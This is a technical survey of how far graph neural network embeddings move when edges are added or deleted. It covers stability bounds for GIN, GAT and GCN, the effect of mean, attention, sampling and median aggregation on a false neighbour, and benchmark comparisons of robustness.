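Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, treated each layer as a bank of graph filters. A filter turns one value per node, $x$, into $\sum_k h_kS^kx$, and its frequency response $h(\lambda)=\sum_kh_k\lambda^k$ is the factor by which it scales the eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. If the response never changes more than $C$ times as fast as $\lambda$, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the filter by at most

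$$C\,(1+\eta\sqrt N)\,\varepsilon+O(\varepsilon^2)$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\eta$, which is at most 8, measures how far the eigenvectors of the perturbation differ from those of $S$. The limit grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ only while $\varepsilon$ is small. Deleting one edge from an unweighted graph already gives $\varepsilon=1$, so the neglected terms may matter. *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Representational Capacity in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) extends this kind of result to a wider family of GNNs.

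Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, used the triangle inequality to bound the drift of a GCN with $L$ layers by

$$\sqrt d\,L\,\|E\|_{op}\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W^{(\ell)}\|_{op}$$

Here $E$ is the change in the degree-weighted adjacency matrix, and $d$ is the number of features, each scaled to length one over all nodes. For degree-preserving rewiring, they also proved that

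$$\|E\|_{op}\le\max_u\frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(m_u+1)}}$$

where $R_u$ is the number of swaps that involve node $u$, $d_u$ is its degree, and $m_u$ is the lowest degree among the neighbours it loses or gains. One swap among nodes with three neighbours each gives a limit of 0.5. Among nodes with 99 neighbours each, the limit is 0.02, since a GCN gives links between well-connected nodes little weight. Kenlay and colleagues expected their bounds to be loose in practice.

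### The GIN bound and the trivial bound

With fixed features and weights, a network's embeddings have a maximum length, which limits the distance between two sets of embeddings however the graph changes. This limit is a trivial bound against which any stability bound can be compared. In November 2026, Gany and colleagues proved stability bounds for GIN and GAT and compared each with a trivial bound of this kind. They call a stability bound informative if it is lower than the trivial one.

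Their GIN theorem applies the one-layer step repeatedly. For a network without bias terms,

$$\|\Phi(S,X)-\Phi(\hat S,X)\|_F\le\delta\Big(\prod_{\ell}\lambda_\ell\Big)\Big(\sum_{t}\prod_{r\ne t}q_r\Big)\|X\|_F$$

with $\delta=\|S-\hat S\|_{op}$ and $q_\ell=|1+\epsilon_\ell|+d_{max}$, where $d_{max}$ is the highest degree in either graph. The changed edges add some drift in each layer $t$, and every other layer $r$ can magnify it by up to $q_r$. The theorem covers edge changes of any size, and the extended version of the paper adds bias terms. It doesn't cover dropout or normalisation layers.

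The trivial bound is $2\big(\prod_\ell\lambda_\ell q_\ell\big)\|X\|_F$. Dividing one bound by the other cancels the weights and the features. If $q$ is the same in every layer, what remains is

$$\frac{\text{stability bound}}{\text{trivial bound}}=\frac{\delta L}{2q}$$

so the stability bound is informative exactly when $\delta<2q/L$. For the four papers, $\delta=1$ and $q=1+2=3$. With two layers, the stability bound is 12, the trivial bound is 36 and the actual drift was 4.7. From six layers on, the stability bound is no better than the trivial one.

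Gany and colleagues calculated the ratio for Cora, where $q=169$, and for molecules from MUTAG, where $q=4$. They deleted edges in four ways, including core deletion, path deletion and the PR-BCD attack. Core deletion removes edges within groups whose members all have many edges to each other, and path deletion removes edges that lie on many shortest paths. PR-BCD searches for the edges whose loss most harms the model's predictions. Sizes are averages over three seeds.

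| Deleted edges | Cora: size $\delta$ | Ratio, 2 layers | Ratio, 8 layers | MUTAG: size $\delta$ | Ratio, 2 layers | Ratio, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% | 4.23 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 1.27 |
| Attack on predictions, 10% | 3.77 | 0.022 | 0.089 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| Core, 10% | 9.20 | 0.054 | 0.218 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| Shortest paths, 10% | 7.50 | 0.044 | 0.178 | 1.66 | 0.41 | 1.66 |
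| Shortest paths, 50% | 12.92 | 0.076 | 0.306 | 2.44 | 0.61 | 2.44 |

For random deletion on Cora with two layers, the ratio is $4.23\times2/(2\times169)=0.025$, and the bound stays informative up to 79 layers. On MUTAG with eight layers, it is $1.27\times8/(2\times4)=1.27$, so the stability bound is higher than the trivial one and adds nothing. (The ratio equals $\delta$ here only because $L=2q$.)

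The wide margin on Cora shows less about GINs than it seems to, because both bounds are large. If the weight matrices have norm one, the two-layer bound for random deletion is about 1,430 times the norm of the features, and the trivial bound is about 57,000 times that norm. Both depend on $q$, which one paper with 168 neighbours determines for the whole graph, although the average paper has only 3.9 neighbours.

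For deletions, both proofs also work with $\|S\|_{op}$ in place of $d_{max}$, because deleting edges never increases that norm. On Cora, $\|S\|_{op}$ is between $\sqrt{168}\approx13$ and 168. At the lower end, both bounds would be much tighter, but the ratio for two layers would rise from 0.025 to 0.30, and the stability bound would stop being informative at seven layers rather than 80. Gany and colleagues did not measure the drift of trained models, so we can't tell from their figures how close either bound is to the actual drift.

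### Why it matters where the edges are

On Cora, core and path deletion produced a perturbation about twice as large as random deletion of the same number of edges. The sizes differ because $S-\hat S$ is the adjacency matrix of the deleted edges, and its operator norm depends on how those edges connect. Ten edges with no node in common give a norm of 1. If all ten meet at one node, the norm is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, and if they join five nodes in every possible pair, it is 4.

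The 4.23 measured for random deletion probably comes mostly from Cora's best-connected paper, which has 168 links. Deleting 10% of those links removes about 17, and $\sqrt{17}\approx4.1$. The Frobenius norm of the same change depends only on the number of deleted edges and is about 32, so a bound that used it would be more than seven times as high.

The attack on predictions gave the smallest perturbation on Cora, 3.77, possibly because an attacker who wants many wrong labels gains little from cutting many links of the same paper. On MUTAG, the attack gave a slightly larger perturbation than random deletion. Since $\delta$ is only an upper bound on how far embeddings can move, these results don't show that core deletion moves a trained GIN's embeddings more than the attack does.

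### Why the GAT bound never wins

A bound for GAT also has to cover the attention weights, since they change with the vectors. For a GAT with one set of attention weights per layer and no bias terms, Gany and colleagues proved that

$$\|\Phi(S,X)-\Phi(\hat S,X)\|_F\le\|S-\hat S\|_F\,\sum_{\ell}\Big(\gamma_\ell\prod_{m>\ell}q_m\Big)$$

$$\gamma_\ell=\sqrt{2N}\,w_\ell B_\ell,\qquad q_\ell=w_\ell\Big(\sqrt{d_{max}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{Nd_{max}}2}\,B_\ell\,\|a^{(\ell)}\|\,w_\ell\Big)$$

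In these formulas, $w_\ell$ is the operator norm of the layer's weight matrix, $a^{(\ell)}$ is its attention vector, and $d_{max}$ now counts each node as its own neighbour. $B_\ell$ is an upper bound on the length of any node's vector entering layer $\ell$, equal to the length of the longest feature row times the norms of all earlier weight matrices. $\gamma_\ell$ accounts for the changed neighbourhoods, and $q_\ell$ accounts for movement from earlier layers, including its effect on the attention weights.

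The trivial bound is $2\sqrt N B_L$, because a weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. With one layer, the stability bound is $\|S-\hat S\|_F\sqrt{2N}\,B_1$. Adding or deleting a single edge changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, so $\|S-\hat S\|_F=\sqrt2$ and the stability bound equals the trivial bound, $2\sqrt N B_1$. Changing more edges or adding more layers can only raise the stability bound relative to the trivial one, so it is never informative for any graph or trained weights.

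The fault lies in the step of the proof that allows a node's row of attention weights to move by $\sqrt2$ whenever the node gains or loses a neighbour, as if it had switched all its attention from one neighbour to another. An edge that carried 1% of the attention therefore counts as much as one that carried 99%.

The appendix contains a sharper version of the step. Let $r_i$ be the attention mass that node $i$ placed on neighbours it loses, and $u_i$ the mass that it places on neighbours it gains. If the vectors entering the layer are the same, the total weight that shifts is exactly $\max(r_i,u_i)$, and the whole attention matrix changes by at most

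$$\sqrt{2\sum_i\max(r_i,u_i)^2}$$

In the earlier example, paper A placed a mass of 0.10 on C, so deleting A–C counts as 0.14 for A's row instead of 1.41. Using the sharper step in the one-layer proof lowers the ratio of the two bounds to $\sqrt{\sum_i\max(r_i,u_i)^2/2}$. If the edge carries 10% of the attention at each end, the ratio is 0.1. For a single edge, the ratio is always below 1 because every node places some attention on itself. A one-layer GAT therefore does have an informative bound, although the published theorem does not provide it. Nobody has yet extended the sharper step to a full bound for several layers.

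A model with an informative bound isn't necessarily more stable, so the trivial bound for GAT doesn't mean that attention is more fragile than summing. For two-layer models on Cora, with weight matrices of norm one and feature rows of length one, the trivial GAT bound limits drift to $2\sqrt{2708}\approx104$ under any change of edges. The informative GIN bound for random deletion is about 74,000 for the same features. Trained weights would change both figures.

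### Averaging over the node features

All these bounds assume the worst about the features as well as the model, because the features enter only through their length. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked how far embeddings move on average over typical features. (*Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations* (2021) had also worked with an average, but over random changes to the links.) In their terms, a signal is one column of the feature matrix, such as the presence of the word "neuron" in every paper. For a graph filter $g$, they define the expected embedding change as the average squared drift over random signals $x$, and prove that

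$$\mathbb E\,\|g(S)x-g(\hat S)x\|^2=\langle K,\,E^\top E\rangle,\qquad E=g(S)-g(\hat S),\quad K=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$$

The formula is exact and holds for any distribution of signals. Each entry $K_{uv}$ is the average product of the values at nodes $u$ and $v$, so it is large and positive when the two nodes tend to have similar values far from zero.

The average drift can be much smaller than the worst case. With the filter $g(S)=S$, which adds up the signal values at a node's neighbours, deleting one edge from Cora causes a squared drift of at most 1 for a signal of length one. The drift reaches this maximum when all the signal's weight is on the two ends of the deleted edge. For a signal in a random direction, the expected squared drift is only $2/2708$, or about 0.0007.

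For the same filter, each changed edge $u$–$v$ contributes $K_{uu}+K_{vv}$. When two changed edges $u$–$v$ and $u$–$v'$ share a node, they also contribute $2K_{vv'}$ if both are additions or both are deletions, and $-2K_{vv'}$ if one is added and the other deleted. Among the four papers, A and B contain one word and C and D the other, so $K$ is 0.5 for papers on the same subject and 0 for papers on different subjects. Adding up both words gives these totals for one layer of the bare GIN:

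| Two changed edges | Relation | Squared drift |
|---|---|---|
| Add B–C and B–D | B gains two similar neighbours | 6 |
| Add B–C, delete C–D | C swaps a neighbour for an unrelated one | 4 |
| Add A–D, delete A–C | A swaps a neighbour for a similar one | 2 |

Signals can also be negatively correlated, for example when members of two communities tend to have opposite values. In that case, replacing a node's link to its own community with a link to the other one does extra damage. Zhang and colleagues point out that this explains the success of DICE, an older attack that deletes links within communities and adds links between them.

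### Several layers

Nonlinear functions between layers rule out an exact formula, so for deeper networks there is again only an upper bound. With ReLU, $d$ features and filters of norm at most $c$ on both graphs, it is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\Phi(S,X)-\Phi(\hat S,X)\|_F^2\le d\,L\,c^{2L-2}\prod_{j=1}^L\|W^{(j)}\|_{op}^2\Big((L-1)\|E\|_{op}^2\,\mathrm{tr}(K)+\langle K,E^\top E\rangle\Big)$$

The published theorem is missing a factor of $L$ after $d$. Its proof assumes that the squared length of a sum is at most the sum of the squared lengths, which is not true in general. One counterexample is a ring of four nodes, each with the value ½, to which both diagonals are added. After two layers that only add up neighbours, each node's value is 4.5 instead of 2, so the squared drift is $4\times2.5^2=25$. The published upper bound is 18, and the corrected one is 36. The exact result for filters is unaffected.

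The correction reduces the benefit of averaging because only the last term depends on how the signals correlate. The other $L-1$ terms still assume the worst case. For a GCN and signals of length one, the corrected bound can be lower than the squared worst-case bound of Kenlay and colleagues by at most a fraction $1/L$, which is half for two layers and a fifth for five.

### Does more drift mean more errors?

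Zhang and colleagues turned their formula into an attack, Prob-PGD, which looks for the edge changes that maximise $\langle K,E^\top E\rangle$. It needs the features but no labels. They compared it with random changes and with Wst-PGD, which maximises the worst-case change. For single filters on six kinds of small graph, Prob-PGD caused the most drift overall. It also caused the most drift in every layer of a five-layer GCN with random weights, although the margin was smaller in deeper layers.

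They then attacked ten trained two-layer models of each type, keeping the weights fixed. On Cora, each attack changed 1,000 edges. The GIN in this table is a simplified version that uses a single-layer perceptron instead of the MLP.

| Changes to Cora | GCN accuracy (%) | GCN drift | GIN accuracy (%) | GIN drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | – | 74.9 | – |
| Random | 78.3 | 93 | 71.8 | 974 |
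| Wst-PGD | 78.5 | 97 | 73.8 | 16,901 |
| Prob-PGD | 77.9 | 106 | 56.7 | 43,565 |

Prob-PGD caused the most drift and the most errors for both models. Wst-PGD moved the GIN's embeddings 17 times as far as random changes did, but it lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, while random changes lowered it by 3.2. GINs with two- and three-layer MLPs showed the same pattern. The GIN's drift varied a lot between the ten models, with a standard deviation of about 12,500 under Wst-PGD. Raw drift isn't comparable between the GCN and the GIN, because their embeddings can differ greatly in length.

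On MUTAG, Prob-PGD lowered the GCN's accuracy from 70.0% to 42.9%. Random changes raised it to 73.2%, even though their drift of 2.2 was not much smaller than Prob-PGD's 3.1. The attacks were large. The appendix limits them to 5% of the squared number of nodes, which allows 16 changes to a molecule of 18 atoms, nearly as many as the molecule has bonds.

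## How do averaging, attention and sampling respond to a bad neighbour?

A stability bound must hold for every possible input to a network, so it can be much larger than the actual change at any one node. For a single layer, we can calculate exactly how far one new neighbour moves a node's aggregate, the vector that the node gets by combining its neighbours' vectors.

In this example, a node has four neighbours, each with the value 1, and a false edge adds a fifth with the value 11. GCN and GAT count a node as its own neighbour, so for them one of the original four is the node itself. Real vectors have many entries, but the calculation is the same for each.

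### The shift from one new neighbour

Let $d$ be the number of old neighbours, $m$ their mean and $x$ the newcomer. The mean moves by

$$\frac{dm+x}{d+1}-m=\frac{x-m}{d+1}$$

which is 10/5 = 2 in the example. A sum moves by the newcomer's whole value, from 4 to 15.

For attention, let $W$ be the total weight of the old neighbours before the softmax normalises the weights, and $w$ the newcomer's weight. If $m$ is now the old weighted mean, the aggregate moves by

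$$\frac{Wm+wx}{W+w}-m=\alpha\,(x-m),\qquad \alpha=\frac{w}{W+w}$$

where $\alpha$ is the newcomer's attention mass. If the newcomer's weight is four times that of each old neighbour, its mass is 4/8 and the shift is 5. If its weight is a quarter of theirs, its mass is 0.25/4.25 and the shift is about 0.59. Attention can therefore do much better or much worse than a mean. In this example, it does better exactly when the newcomer's weight is below the average weight of the old neighbours.

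| Aggregation scheme | Shift | 4 old neighbours | 99 old neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $(x-m)/(d+1)$ | 2 | 0.10 |
| Sum | $x$ | 11 | 11 |
| GCN weighting | $x/\sqrt{(d+1)\,\tilde d_x}$, minus a small reduction in the old terms | 2.07 | 0.10 |
| Attention, newcomer's weight four times the others' | $\alpha(x-m)$ | 5 | 0.39 |
| Attention, newcomer's weight a quarter of the others' | $\alpha(x-m)$ | 0.59 | 0.03 |
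| Maximum | $x$ minus the old maximum, or 0 if $x$ is lower | 10 | 10 |
| Median | At most half the gap between two adjacent middle values | 0 | 0 |

The sum shifts by the same amount however many neighbours the node already has, but the sum itself grows with their number. Relative to the old aggregate, the new neighbour moves the sum by 275% when there are four old neighbours and by 11% when there are 99. It moves the mean by 200% and 10%, so much of the difference between the two schemes is scale. They differ more fundamentally when the new neighbour is typical, with the value 1. The mean then stays the same, but the sum still moves by 1 because it also encodes the number of neighbours.

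For the GCN, a false link to a paper with few neighbours can do more damage than one to a well-connected paper with the same features. The table assumes that the new neighbour ends up with as many neighbours as the node itself. For a node with four old neighbours, the shift rises from 2.07 to 3.35 if the false link is the new neighbour's only link, and falls to 0.36 if the new neighbour is a hub with $\tilde d_x=100$.

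Deleting a neighbour moves a weighted average by that neighbour's attention mass times its distance from the weighted mean of the others. If one neighbour receives 90% of a node's attention, losing that link moves the aggregate by 90% of this distance, compared with 20% for an unweighted mean over five neighbours. A model that gives most neighbours almost no attention is therefore well protected against false links but vulnerable to losing the few links it uses. Gany and colleagues used the same attention masses in the sharper step of their proof.

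### Does sampling neighbours help?

GraphSAGE averages over a random sample of neighbours. The algorithm in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* draws them uniformly. Suppose GraphSAGE draws two of the node's five neighbours. The sample includes the newcomer with probability 2/5, and the mean is then 6, a shift of 5. Otherwise the shift is 0. The expected shift is 2/5 × 5 = 2, the same as without sampling.

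For a draw of $k$ different neighbours from $d+1$, where the old ones are all alike, the general result is

$$\text{expected shift}=\frac{x-m}{d+1},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=|x-m|\sqrt{\frac1{d+1}\Big(\frac1k-\frac1{d+1}\Big)}$$

In the example, the standard deviation of the shift is about 2.4 when neighbours are sampled without repeats and 2.8 when the same neighbour can be drawn twice. Sampling without repeats raises the expected squared shift from 4 to 10 because it adds variance without lowering the average shift.

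Sampling can make the prediction more or less robust than using the full mean, depending on where the decision boundary is. If the label changes when the aggregate exceeds 4, the full mean of 3 is safe, but 40% of the draws change the label. If the boundary is at 2.5, the full mean always changes the label, while sampling changes it only 40% of the time. Averaging the aggregate over many draws brings it back to the full mean, and so restores the full shift.

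The size of the draw matters only for nodes with more neighbours than the number drawn. Hamilton and colleagues used draws of 25 and 10. Either draw, if made without repeats, would include every neighbour of the average Cora paper. The average product in Amazon Computers has almost 36 neighbours, so an added neighbour would have a 27% chance of being included in a draw of 10.

Any reduction in the expected shift has to come from another part of GraphSAGE. It could come from the separate path for the node's own vector, which a new neighbour can't affect in the first layer, or from the rescaling to length one, because two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart. Suppose the node's own value is also 1 and there are no trained weights. Before the false edge is added, the joined vector (1, 1) rescales to (0.71, 0.71). With the full mean, (1, 3) rescales to (0.32, 0.95), which is 0.46 away. With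 sampling, 40% of draws give (1, 6), which ends up 0.61 away, and the rest give no shift, so the average distance is 0.24. Sampling reduces the average shift in this example because rescaling limits the shift in draws that include the false neighbour. The old neighbours here are identical, but when they differ, sampling also moves the embedding on a clean graph.

Sampling during training could also help, because a model trained on different neighbours in each round may learn not to depend on any one of them, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

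### Why GAT protects only one end of a false edge

The attention shifts of 5 and 0.59 can occur at the two ends of the same edge. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that the original GAT ranks all neighbours in the same order for every node. If we split the attention vector $a$ into two halves, the score of neighbour $u$ at node $v$ is

$$\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^\top Wh_v+a_2^\top Wh_u\big)$$

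The first term is the same for all of $v$'s neighbours, so only the second affects their order. The node's own vector can make the differences between their attention weights larger or smaller, but it can't reverse the order. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

Suppose papers on neural networks have the value 1, papers on databases have the value 11, and a trained GAT gives neural-network papers four times the weight of database papers. A false edge joins one paper of each kind, each of which already has four neighbours on its own subject. For the neural-network paper, the false neighbour gets a quarter of the weight of each old neighbour, and the weighted average of the neighbours' values moves by 0.59. For the database paper, the false neighbour gets four times the weight of each old neighbour, and the average moves by 5.

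The database paper's scores may be negative, and LeakyReLU is flatter for negative inputs. With the slope of 0.2 that Veličković and colleagues used, the fourfold preference shrinks to a factor of $4^{0.2}\approx1.3$ and the shift falls to 2.5, which is still more than the 2 for a mean. Several sets of attention weights, called heads, allow several rankings, but each head has the same limitation.

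GATv2, the remedy that Brody and colleagues proposed, changes the order of the operations:

$$e(h_v,h_u)=a^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_v\,\|\,h_u]\big)$$

GATv2 puts the nonlinearity between the two trained layers, so the attention score can depend on the combination of the two nodes. For example, it can give database papers more weight when the node is a database paper, and neural-network papers more weight when the node is a neural-network paper. In an artificial task where every node had to pick out a different neighbour, GAT with one head couldn't fit even the training data, while GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on the test data.

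To test robustness to noise, Brody and colleagues added random false edges to two large graphs and trained each model on the result. Averaged over ten runs, GATv2's accuracy fell less than GAT's as the noise increased. The researchers suggest that GATv2 can distinguish false edges from true ones. Because the models trained on the noisy graphs, they could learn what false edges look like, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on clean data would respond to a bad neighbour.

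### Can features reveal a false edge?

Even a flexible score helps only if the features distinguish bad neighbours from good ones. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) studies when they do in the contextual stochastic block model, where $K$ is again the distance between the class centres in standard deviations.

An edge between the classes looks like one within a class if the features point to the wrong class at exactly one end. With $K=1$, features point to the right class for 69% of nodes, so this happens for 2 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 43% of the edges between classes. The figure is 27% for $K=2$, 12% for $K=3$ and 1% for $K=5$. Fountoulakis and colleagues state a lower limit for every attention mechanism, which is 19% for $K=1$. Strictly, a mechanism that treated every edge as one between classes would make no such mistakes, but it would also reject all the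 true neighbours.

They distinguish two regimes:

- **Easy:** $K$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$ as the number of nodes $n$ grows. A suitable attention mechanism then identifies every edge between classes and gives it almost no weight. But in this regime a linear classifier can also label every node correctly from its features alone, without any graph.
- **Hard:** $K$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. If it stays bounded, then for almost all nodes the original GAT gives at least 90% of the neighbours in each class a weight within a constant factor of $1/d$, so it behaves much like a mean. Both attention cases in the example fit this description, since a factor of four is a constant.

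Attention therefore works best in the easy regime, where it is least needed for prediction. It can still improve the embeddings there, because a mean would mix in the false neighbours' vectors even if a classifier could do without them.

However, protecting the class isn't the same as protecting the embedding. In the mechanism that Fountoulakis and colleagues constructed, the score is proportional to

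$$|a+b|-|a-b|$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the positions of the two nodes on the line between the class centres, with zero halfway. If the node is at 1, a neighbour at 1 and a newcomer at 11 both give a value of 2. They get equal weight, so the aggregate moves by 2, as it would with a mean. A newcomer at −11 gives −2 and so gets less weight. The mechanism discounts neighbours that seem to belong to the other class, but not extreme ones that seem to belong to the node's own class.

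The same construction can also ignore a useless graph. Multiplying the scores by a large enough constant directs nearly all the attention to neighbours on the node's own side of zero, which always include the node itself. The aggregate then stays on that side regardless of the other edges. Multiplying by zero gives a plain mean. In principle, attention can therefore classify at least as well as the better of a mean and a linear classifier that ignores the graph. But Fountoulakis and colleagues set the weights by formula, using the class centres, so their experiments don't show that training would find those weights.

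### When attention makes the noise worse

*Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simpler rule for one-dimensional features. A neighbour gets the score $t$ if its feature has the same sign as the node's, and $-t$ otherwise. With $t=0$, the rule is a mean.

If the features are clean, a layer multiplies the distance between the class centres by

$$\frac{pe^t-qe^{-t}}{pe^t+qe^{-t}}$$

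where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of an edge within and between classes. With $p/q=4.2$, as in the block model modelled on Cora, a mean keeps 62% of the distance and attention with $t=1$ keeps 94%. The proof assumes many more neighbours per node than Cora has, so these percentages are only illustrative.

If the features are mostly noise, a matching sign is often a coincidence. The node then favours neighbours whose errors resemble its own, and the errors no longer cancel. After one layer, the variance is of the order of

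$$\Big((e^t-e^{-t})^2+\frac1{n(p+q)}\Big)\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance before. The second term comes from ordinary averaging and shrinks as nodes gain neighbours. The first comes from attention and doesn't shrink.

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to the features of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. GAT was more accurate than a GCN at low noise and less accurate at high noise. A model with a GCN layer followed by an attention layer stayed accurate throughout, probably because the first layer averaged out some of the noise before attention compared the features.

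*Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (Laha, Liu and Austern, 2026) presents another way to stop errors from reinforcing each other. The task is to predict a number for each node from noisy features. The graph has true edges, which join nodes with similar underlying features, and false edges, which join random pairs. The method splits each feature vector in half, uses one half to decide which neighbours to keep, and averages the other half over those neighbours, so the errors that affect the choice don't enter that average. It then swaps the roles of the two halves.

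They proved that this can recover the underlying features even when false neighbours outnumber true ones. Suppose a node has about $n^a$ true neighbours and $n^b$ false ones, and the noise has the same variance as the features. The proof then requires

$$b<a+\frac{1-a}8$$

With $n=30{,}000$ and $a=0.72$, the values in their simulations, this allows about 1.4 false neighbours per true one, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for graphs that grow without limit, so this figure is only a rough guide.

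A second theorem covers networks that average over all neighbours but keep a separate path for the node's own vector, much as GraphSAGE does. When false neighbours dominate, the separate path preserves the node's own information, but the network can't beat the best prediction from the node's noisy features alone, however many layers it has. The proof requires activation functions that are symmetric about zero, which excludes ReLU.

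On three real graphs with added random edges and artificial prediction targets, the method beat a GCN for nodes with many neighbours, and a fully trained attention network did better still. For nodes with few neighbours, Laha and colleagues used a GCN instead, because averaging over one or two selected neighbours removes little noise. The experiments measured prediction error but not how far the embeddings moved.

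Fewer studies directly measure how much attention false edges receive. *Weighted Graph Clustering via Scale Contraction and Graph Structure Learning* (2026) reports this measurement for CeeGCN, a clustering model that uses edge weights as well as features. Over 604 nodes, noisy edges consistently received less attention than clean ones. For one node examined in detail, three noisy neighbours received no attention. The edge weights may explain part of this result, so it doesn't carry over directly to GAT.

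### Aggregating with a median

Robust statistics offers schemes that don't have to learn which neighbours are bad. They are usually judged by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can push the result arbitrarily far. A single bad neighbour can do this to a mean, a sum or a maximum, so with four good neighbours their breakdown point is 1/5, while the median's is 1/2. In the example, the median stays at 1 when three bad neighbours with the value 11 are added, then moves to 6 with a fourth and to 11 with a fifth.

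GAT can also break down with a single added neighbour. If the attention score rises with the neighbour's value, its attention weight approaches one as that value grows. The aggregate then moves almost all the way to the new neighbour.

In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing the GCN's weighted mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest values. With 20% discarded at each end, one newcomer in the example leaves the trimmed mean at 1, but two raise it to 3.5.

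To show the weakness of the weighted mean, they trained a GCN and tried every possible single-edge change at each node. Adding an edge could change the prediction for 79.6% of nodes in Cora and 84.7% in CiteSeer, while deleting one could do so for only 14.3% and 13.8%. They attribute the difference to the breakdown point, since removing a value can't push a mean to infinity. But the attacker also had far more additions to choose from. In their version of Cora, the average node has about four edges to delete and almost 2,500 possible new neighbours, so the worst addition would probably do more harm than the worst deletion under many other aggregation schemes too.

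A median can also ignore changes that matter. Consider again the node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, in the block model with $K=1$. Give its own class the value 1 and the other class the value 11, and add neighbours from the other class:

| Neighbours added | Log-odds of the original class | Sum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | 14 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
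| 2 | 0.50 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | −0.94 | 47 | 6.7 | 11 |

Each new neighbour lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount and raises the sum by a fixed amount. The mean changes less with each addition, while the median doesn't change after the first and then jumps twice. If every edge is real evidence, the sum follows that evidence most closely, even though it shifts the most. The median makes more sense if the extra edges are mistakes.

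### The Soft Medoid

A median for each entry is also awkward to train, and it can combine entries from different neighbours into a vector that resembles none of them. The medoid avoids the second problem by choosing the neighbour with the smallest total distance to all the others. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, turned this choice into a weighted average that a network can train with, the Soft Medoid:

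$$\sum_i s_ix_i,\qquad s_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\Big(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\Big)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly distance affects the weights. As $T$ approaches zero, the result approaches the medoid, and as $T$ grows, it approaches the mean. Like attention, the Soft Medoid weights the neighbours, but it computes the weights from the distances between them, without a trained score.

In the example, each old neighbour has a total distance of 10 to the others, and the newcomer has a total distance of 40. With $T=30$, the newcomer's weight is $e^{-1}=0.37$ times that of each old neighbour, and the aggregate moves by 0.84. With $T=10$, it moves by 0.12. Moving the newcomer farther away reduces its weight faster than it increases its distance, so with $T=30$ no single newcomer can move this aggregate by more than about 0.85.

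Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid's breakdown point approaches 1/2 at any fixed temperature. When they combined it with the GCN's degree weights, the guarantee required the bad neighbours to have less total weight than the good ones. Added neighbours with few connections therefore count for more here too. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves the same breakdown point for the Soft Median, a related scheme for large graphs.

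A breakdown point guarantees only that the shift is finite, not that it is small, and it gives little protection to nodes with few neighbours. If a paper has one true citation and gains one false one, half of its neighbours are bad, and a median over them lands midway between the two. Including the paper's own vector in the median restores a majority, but a second false citation removes it.

Geisler and colleagues report that their scheme made predictions on Cora-ML three times as robust to changed edges, and eight times as robust for nodes with few neighbours. However, *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Mujkanovic and colleagues in which most of the popular defences did little or no better than an undefended model.

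## What do experiments comparing aggregation schemes show?

When a node gains one false neighbour, attention can do better or worse than a mean, depending on the learned weights. Several benchmarks have therefore compared trained GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models on damaged graphs. Their results differ on which model is most robust, and none measured how far the embeddings moved.

### A test of recovered communities

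Goel and colleagues published the most detailed comparison in September 2025. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with about 25 neighbours each, and varied the share of edges that leave a community from 10% (strong communities) to 50% (weak ones). Each node had 32 features centred on its community's mean. A GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE model learned to predict the communities from labels, and three other models learned to find them without labels. The researchers then damaged the graphs in four ways:

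- **Feature shift:** random noise with a mean of up to 4
- **Wide feature noise:** random noise with a spread of up to 20
- **Random deletion:** removing the edges of up to 70% of nodes, chosen at random
- **Targeted deletion:** the same, but favouring nodes on many shortest paths

They averaged each result over 50 runs and scored it by element-centric similarity (ECS), which compares the recovered groups with the true ones. The general definition uses random walks between nodes that share a group, so it also covers overlapping groups. When every node belongs to exactly one group, it simplifies to

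$$\mathrm{ECS}=\frac1n\sum_v\frac{|c_v\cap c'_v|}{\max(|c_v|,|c'_v|)}$$

where $c_v$ is the true group of node $v$ and $c'_v$ the recovered one. Suppose a model puts papers A, B and C in one group and D in another, although C belongs with D. The papers score 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2, so the ECS is 0.54 even though 75% of the labels are right. If the model instead swapped the two labels on all four papers, the accuracy would be 0 but the ECS would be 1, because the groups themselves would be correct.

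The table shows how much of its original score each model lost at the highest level of damage. The ranges cover the five community strengths.

| Damage | GAT: loss (%) | GraphSAGE: loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shift | 69–84.9 | 64–78.9 |
| Wide feature noise | 35.7–46.8 | 28.6–39.1 |
| Random deletion | 76–83.3 | 70.4–78.6 |
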